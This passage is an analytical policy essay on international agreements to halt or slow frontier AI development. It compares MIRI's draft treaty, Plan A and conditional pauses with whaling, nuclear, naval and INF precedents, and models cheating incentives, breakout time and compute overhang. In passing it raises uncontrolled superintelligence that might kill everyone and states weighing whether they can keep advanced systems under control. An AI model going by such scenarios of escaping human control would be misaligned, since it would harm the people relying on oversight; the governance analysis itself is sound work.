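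Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing leading AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a poor example, since any one of its five members could end it for all of them. Without a withdrawal clause, the default rules of treaty law would also apply, and they presume that parties may not leave. Finke suggests that an outsider catching up might then count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify leaving. But a state can invoke that rule only if the parties did not foresee the change, and researchers are already discussing the possibility that an outsider catches up.

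### The dispute over MIRI's exit plan

Some researchers who favour a slower, supervised advance to superintelligence say MIRI's draft has no real exit plan. They accept that alignment might take decades but don't think a halt must last that long. They think more capable AI systems could help solve alignment if people kept them under control, and that a broad ban on AI research would slow the work meant to end the halt. One of them reported that such halts often broke down in the group's simulation exercises, so a longer halt would have more time to fail.

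Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a governing body that can loosen the rules once researchers make a credible case for safety. They see no point in specifying the test now, because later officials will know more. A safety team could apply for more computing power, and the draft lets the technical body authorize exceptions for safety evaluations and other uses. The critics respond that if the body began to approve more capable systems, it would be carrying out the plan that they themselves propose.

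MIRI's draft has a procedure for lifting the halt but no test that, once met, would require anyone to use it. The last steps of its suggested path are to solve the problems of superintelligence and then build it safely, so the halt is meant to end. Finke's plan could also finish its first five years without an agreed test. The two sides disagree more about whether researchers can safely learn from more capable systems than about how to word an exit clause.

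### Conditional pauses and slowdowns

The Existential Risk Observatory first proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024, and Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors described it in a 2025 paper. The treaty would let development continue by default, but projects above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A pause would presumably end once the institutes changed their assessment, without any amendment to the treaty. But the network would need a rule for settling disagreements, for instance if the American institute wanted to end a pause and the Chinese one did not.

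Other proposals from 2026 aim to slow AI development instead of halting it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the scenario's "Plan A" as an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Even with the delay, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

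Under Plan A, if a state broke the deal, the parties would destroy each other's data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this threat is not credible. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start an exchange that would destroy both. By the same logic, even if the United States broke the agreement, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own in return, and it might prefer to race. Destroying the centres might not even let China catch up, because the United States could first copy its most advanced models to safety.

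Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said they favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in 2026, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A statement quoted by Larsen, one of the researchers behind *AI 2040*, calls for governments to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

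## How far the precedents apply to AI

In debates about an AI halt, some people cite moratoria that became permanent bans, and others cite arms treaties that collapsed. But none of the restrictions examined so far covered a technology that was improving as fast as AI or that so many companies wanted to sell.

### The fear that a halt would become permanent

The philosopher Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause presented as brief could become a "de facto permaban". He thinks the danger depends on who imposes the pause. A leading developer that pauses alone has to resume once its competitors catch up, whereas a tightly enforced international ban would leave nowhere for development to continue. In his account, a halt could also drag on without anyone intending it if the people who decide are never very old or very ill, since they may always prefer to wait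 a few more years. He expects rivalry to prevent this, except under one dominant power or an international body with broad discretion over timing. The two-member council in MIRI's draft would come close to such a body.

Bostrom also estimates how long a delay should last, counting only the expected remaining life of people alive today. Suppose the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. People face a yearly risk of death of m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The wait that maximizes expected life is:

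t = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

In this model, the yearly risk of death is 1/40 before superintelligence and 1/1,400 after it, assuming superintelligence would largely cure ageing. If the initial risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years; if it starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months. In either case, a halt as long as the whaling moratorium would leave people alive today worse off than no halt.

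Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation leaves out future generations, and anyone who counted them would probably accept a much longer wait. He adds that the calculation does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, makes the main argument from precedent that an AI halt could become permanent. He sorts technology moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The second includes bans on human cloning and the nuclear test halt of 1958. He estimates a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions, with no fixed end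 date, that delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

The 1958 nuclear testing halt does not belong in Barnett's second group, because the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. The two groups omit restrictions that collapsed, so they make permanence look more likely than it is. The pauses that ended quickly are also weak precedents for lifting a treaty. Scientists declared one and the US government imposed the other, so neither needed the consent of rival states to end. Rules for doing the work more safely replaced both pauses.

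Barnett's other examples come from national policy. In 2011 Germany suspended operation of some nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. He expects an AI halt to last by default in a similar way, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe and some people will want the halt for other purposes, such as protecting jobs.

Supporters' arguments lend some weight to the idea that a halt could continue after scientists judged AI safe. Scher and colleagues note that people who do not worry about misaligned AI may still support a halt because of unemployment or misuse. They also cite a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Scientists could reach that consensus while the public still opposed lifting the ban, much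 as many governments came to oppose whaling regardless of the state of whale stocks. But the whaling moratorium lasted while demand for whale meat was weak, so it is conjecture that an AI halt could last for decades against strong demand.

### Predictions that it would fail or never form

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, leaves the argument about permanence to Barnett. Belrose doubts that governments could establish a global pause, because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. Belrose also fears that the institutions needed to enforce one could lead to permanent tyranny. Most of the essay assumes a pause in only some countries, and predicts that careless researchers would move abroad and other governments would try to get ahead. Those predictions apply less to an agreement that included the United States and China.

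The terms could also prevent a deal. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Unequal terms do not always prevent agreement, however. In 1922 Japan accepted naval limits that gave it a smaller fleet than the United States, although it gave notice of withdrawal twelve years later.

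Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that arms control is a good model for setting limits on AI but a poor one for enforcing them. He thinks a freeze fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. But the United States stayed in the INF Treaty for about five years after formally accusing Russia of a violation, and it kept to the nuclear test halt despite similar suspicions. Amir also notes that China's SMIC was making advanced chips within a year of tighter American export controls. This is better evidence of how a state responds when a rival denies it a technology than of how it would treat a limit it had accepted.

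*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a post by one of the researchers behind *AI 2040*, reports a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. That equals a risk of about 7% a year, which is close to the rate at which great-power arms limits have ended. Both figures draw on a few similar treaties, so their agreement is limited evidence for the estimate. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, cites New START and the Iran nuclear deal as the clearest precedents.

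### The supporters' reply

Supporters of a halt respond to fears that it would become permanent by pointing out that governments can review its limits. The whaling moratorium also had a review date, but this did not help because the members had never agreed what finding would oblige them to act. Governments could set an easier test for ending an AI halt than proof that superintelligence is safe. Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, mentions pausing only until a regulatory agency exists. It would be easy to verify that the agency existed, but its existence would not show that it could control the danger.

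One reply to the prediction that a halt would fail is that rivals have limited important weapons before, even during the Cold War. This is true, and it is the best evidence that an agreement could form. But nuclear arms control began after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do, whereas governments would have to agree to an AI halt before anyone had built the system they feared. Governments did ban Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing before either had begun, but they gave up little by doing so.

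Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because developing leading AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify some agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Verification also requires someone to decide what the evidence means. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that the plan describes monitoring in detail but includes no procedures for making decisions.

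### Comparing AI with earlier restrictions

The table compares an AI halt with six earlier restrictions. The entries for the earlier restrictions summarize their histories, but those for AI are partly forecasts.

| Restriction | Visibility of violations | Gain before detection | Commercial interest in resuming | Time to rebuild capacity | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | Low without inspectors | Small | Weak and falling | Short where fleets remain | Other meat |
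| Antarctic mining ban | High for extraction, low for prospecting | Small | None yet | Probably many years | Minerals from elsewhere |
| Nuclear test halt | High above about 0.5 kilotons | Small | Little | Months or longer | Simulations and small experiments |
| Naval limits | High for new ships, lower for their exact size | Moderate | Some, from shipyards | Several years | Smaller warships |
| INF Treaty | Low for disguised tests | Moderate | Weak | Weeks to test, years to deploy | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
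| Landmine ban | Low | Small | Weak | One to two years | Few for slowing an invasion |
| AI halt | High for large data centres, low for algorithms and small clusters | Possibly decisive | Very strong | Weeks with existing chips, years without | Existing AI models, for some uses |

AI most resembles nuclear testing in visibility, because states can easily detect large violations but may never find small ones. But weapons designers learn little from a tiny nuclear explosion, while researchers on a small AI project might discover an algorithm that makes large data centres unnecessary.

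Nuclear testing is also the best precedent for offering a substitute for the banned activity. The American weapons laboratories accepted a test ban in return for money and powerful computers. AI companies might similarly tolerate a halt if they could keep selling access to their existing models, as MIRI's draft would allow. But the laboratories had little left to learn from tests, whereas AI companies expect their next systems to be worth far more than their present ones.

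No earlier case involved nearly as much commercial interest as AI does. This makes an AI halt more likely to collapse, and less likely to become permanent, than the record suggests. Commercial interest could also prevent states from agreeing to a halt at all. A list of past agreements cannot show how likely that is, because it leaves out the agreements that states never reached.

### When cheating on an AI halt would pay

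In the repeated game described earlier, complying is at least as good as cheating if δ^L is at least (t − c)/(t − p). Let c = 3 and p = 1 as before, with time in years and δ = 0.9. Suppose other states would take six months to detect and respond to forbidden training in a large data centre, but four years for a covert programme on hidden chips. Both lags are guesses, since nobody has yet run an inspection system for AI training.

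With a lag of six months, a state does better by complying unless cheating brings it more than about 40 a year, or 13 times what it gets from compliance. With a lag of four years, that threshold drops to about 6.8. If the state also expects an even chance that the deal will end within ten years for other reasons, the two thresholds fall to about 25 and 5. A forecast of collapse could therefore make collapse more likely if it is widely believed.

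The AI programmes that are hardest to find may also gain the least, because they would have little computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. Alexander says inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If so, a state might be tempted to run a larger project, but inspectors would be able to detect it.

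A much more efficient algorithm would remove this protection. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant noted that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run many superintelligent systems. The deal would then hold only if each government feared its own systems enough not to run them. The post puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes Plan A, or comes close enough to end it, at around 20%.

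The calculation so far assumes that a violator loses its advantage after detection. Suppose instead that a violator gets 5 a year until detection, and afterwards 10 a year for good if it has secured a lasting lead or 1 a year if it has not. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of securing the lead exceeds about 21% when detection takes six months, or about 11% when it takes four years. The longer delay also gives the violator more time to secure the lead.

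A government that feared superintelligence would be less tempted to break a halt. If it thought success had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and valued disaster at zero, the thresholds would rise to about 47% and 24%. Nuclear rivals had less of this shared interest in restraint, because a state that secretly built more warheads did not expect to lose control of them. It is uncertain whether governments will fear their own AI systems in this way, but how long a halt lasts may depend more on that than on any inspection clause.

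### The Iran deal and breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 would keep every party a set time away from dangerous AI, on the model of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. That deal raised American estimates of Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Turning the uranium into a weapon would have taken additional time. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accepted limits on how much uranium it kept and how far it enriched it.

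The one-year breakout margin was meant to give other governments time to respond if inspectors saw Iran preparing to break out. A notice period serves the same purpose when a state leaves a treaty openly, but a breakout margin also gives governments time when a state gives no notice.

The deal took effect in January 2016. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits, but in May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions. He objected, among other things, that some of the limits would expire. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty, so he could withdraw without notice. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and within a few years American officials put its breakout time at a week or two. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. UN sanctions returned that September, and Iran declared the deal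 over in October.

The one-year margin worked as designed while the deal operated, but it could not stop a party from leaving, and it disappeared once Iran rebuilt its capacity. The deal also restrained only one state, which had no nuclear weapons, whereas an AI version would have to restrain the states that enforced it.

The 2026 proposal would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous systems. It counts a system as dangerous if it can improve AI without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The margin is long so that, even if the estimate is wrong, the true figure will hopefully be at least a year.

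Breakout time is harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. With a fixed number of centrifuges, it is roughly the work remaining divided by the work the machines do each year. But AI systems can speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away at today's pace, but the pace doubles after each third of the distance. The first third takes a year, the second six months and the last three months, so dangerous AI is actually 21 months away. Nobody knows the rate of acceleration, or exactly how capable a system would have to be to pose a danger.

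The proposal would widen the margin by limiting chips and perhaps deleting the strongest existing models, including GPT-6. But nobody can recall models that developers have already released for download. By the proposal's estimate, these are only six to eight months behind the leading ones, so deletion alone would gain about that much time. The authority in charge would also have to tighten the limits whenever better algorithms leaked, so governments would have to keep agreeing to give up more.

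### Progress that accumulates during a halt

If chips and algorithms keep improving while a halt prevents their use for larger models, developers can apply years of improvements at once when the halt ends. Researchers call this an overhang. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, so the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years. If the largest training runs would otherwise have grown fourfold each year, a 16-fold jump would equal two years of that growth.

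Better algorithms could matter far more. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. At that rate, algorithms would become about 10,000 times as efficient in a decade. He thinks small groups make most of this progress, in which case a limit on large training runs would hardly slow it. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan instead estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If a halt prevented 90% of those halvings, algorithms would become about 2.5 times as efficient in a decade. How dangerous an overhang would be depends largely on which view is right, and no treaty precedent can settle that.

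The parties to a halt could lift it together gradually. For example, doubling the compute limit every six months would phase in a sixteenfold hardware gain over two years. Belrose expects politics to make any such schedule rapid or haphazard. If the halt collapsed, there would be no schedule, and each side would have reason to use all its compute before its rivals did.

The precedents give some support to the fear that AI would advance explosively once a halt ended. After the first nuclear test halt collapsed, nuclear tests became about four times as frequent as before the halt. States began building or testing previously restricted weapons within weeks of the end of the naval limits and the INF Treaty, having prepared while the restrictions still applied. But a backlog of warhead designs cannot speed up its own development, as AI might, so it remains conjecture that the end of an AI halt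 would lead to an explosive advance.

An overhang could also prolong a halt. Barnett suggests that if people foresee a sudden jump in capabilities when the restriction ends, they may refuse to lift it, and the jump then grows with each year they wait. A halt could also last longer if it confined safety researchers to weak systems. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once a nearly deployable system exists, so an early halt might produce less safety progress per year than its supporters hope.

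Cheating would become easier as technology improved. Alexander argues that once an ordinary university's computers could train dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states would be verifiable. He therefore thinks those states should achieve what they want from a deal within a decade or two.

MIRI's draft would restrict AI research and control chips to limit the overhang. Plan A instead calls for building more chips during the slowdown, partly so that developers have enough computing power to use safer but less efficient methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls these chips "dry tinder" because they would make a renewed race faster. It suggests putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Each side would destroy its own centres if the other tried to seize them, and both would return to a smaller, previously agreed stock of chips.

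### Destroying chips

A halt that left data centres intact would be quick to reverse, and therefore also quick to break. If the parties destroyed most AI chips, a state that wanted to resume would first have to make or buy new ones. That could take years, especially if inspectors also controlled the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes these machines. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan preferred restricting the supply of chips to suppressing algorithms, and thought that restricting supply could by itself gain 15 to 30 years.

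The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for an AI halt. The United States had destroyed its missiles and closed its production lines, so it was slow to deploy new missiles after the treaty ended. But destroying missiles did not prevent the treaty from ending, because Russia developed a new missile while the treaty was still in force.

Destroying the chips would delay the benefits of AI if the parties later lifted the halt. The missiles had no civilian use, whereas the chips can run existing AI models for medicine and business. If the halt had a 7% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of collapse over ten years would be about 52%. If rebuilding took four years, destroying the chips would give up to four years of extra warning in about half of cases and impose up to four years of unwanted delay in the other half. Someone who thought an uncontrolled race might kill everyone would accept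 that trade-off, but someone who shared Bostrom's concern for people dying now might refuse it.

The delay would be shorter for a state with better chip factories, so destroying existing chips could turn a rough balance into a long lead for that state. It would then have more to gain if the halt collapsed, and its rival would have more reason to oppose lifting the halt.

The parties could instead store chips under joint guard, ideally where no single government could seize them. They could then lift the halt faster than if the chips had to be rebuilt, which fits the aim Rodriguez and Cox describe for Plan A of keeping the slowdown reversible. But a state that did seize the chips could resume the halted work within weeks. Storage therefore suits a halt that governments expect to end within a few years, while destruction makes more sense if they expect the danger to last for decades. They would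 have to choose at the start, when they knew least about how long the danger would last.
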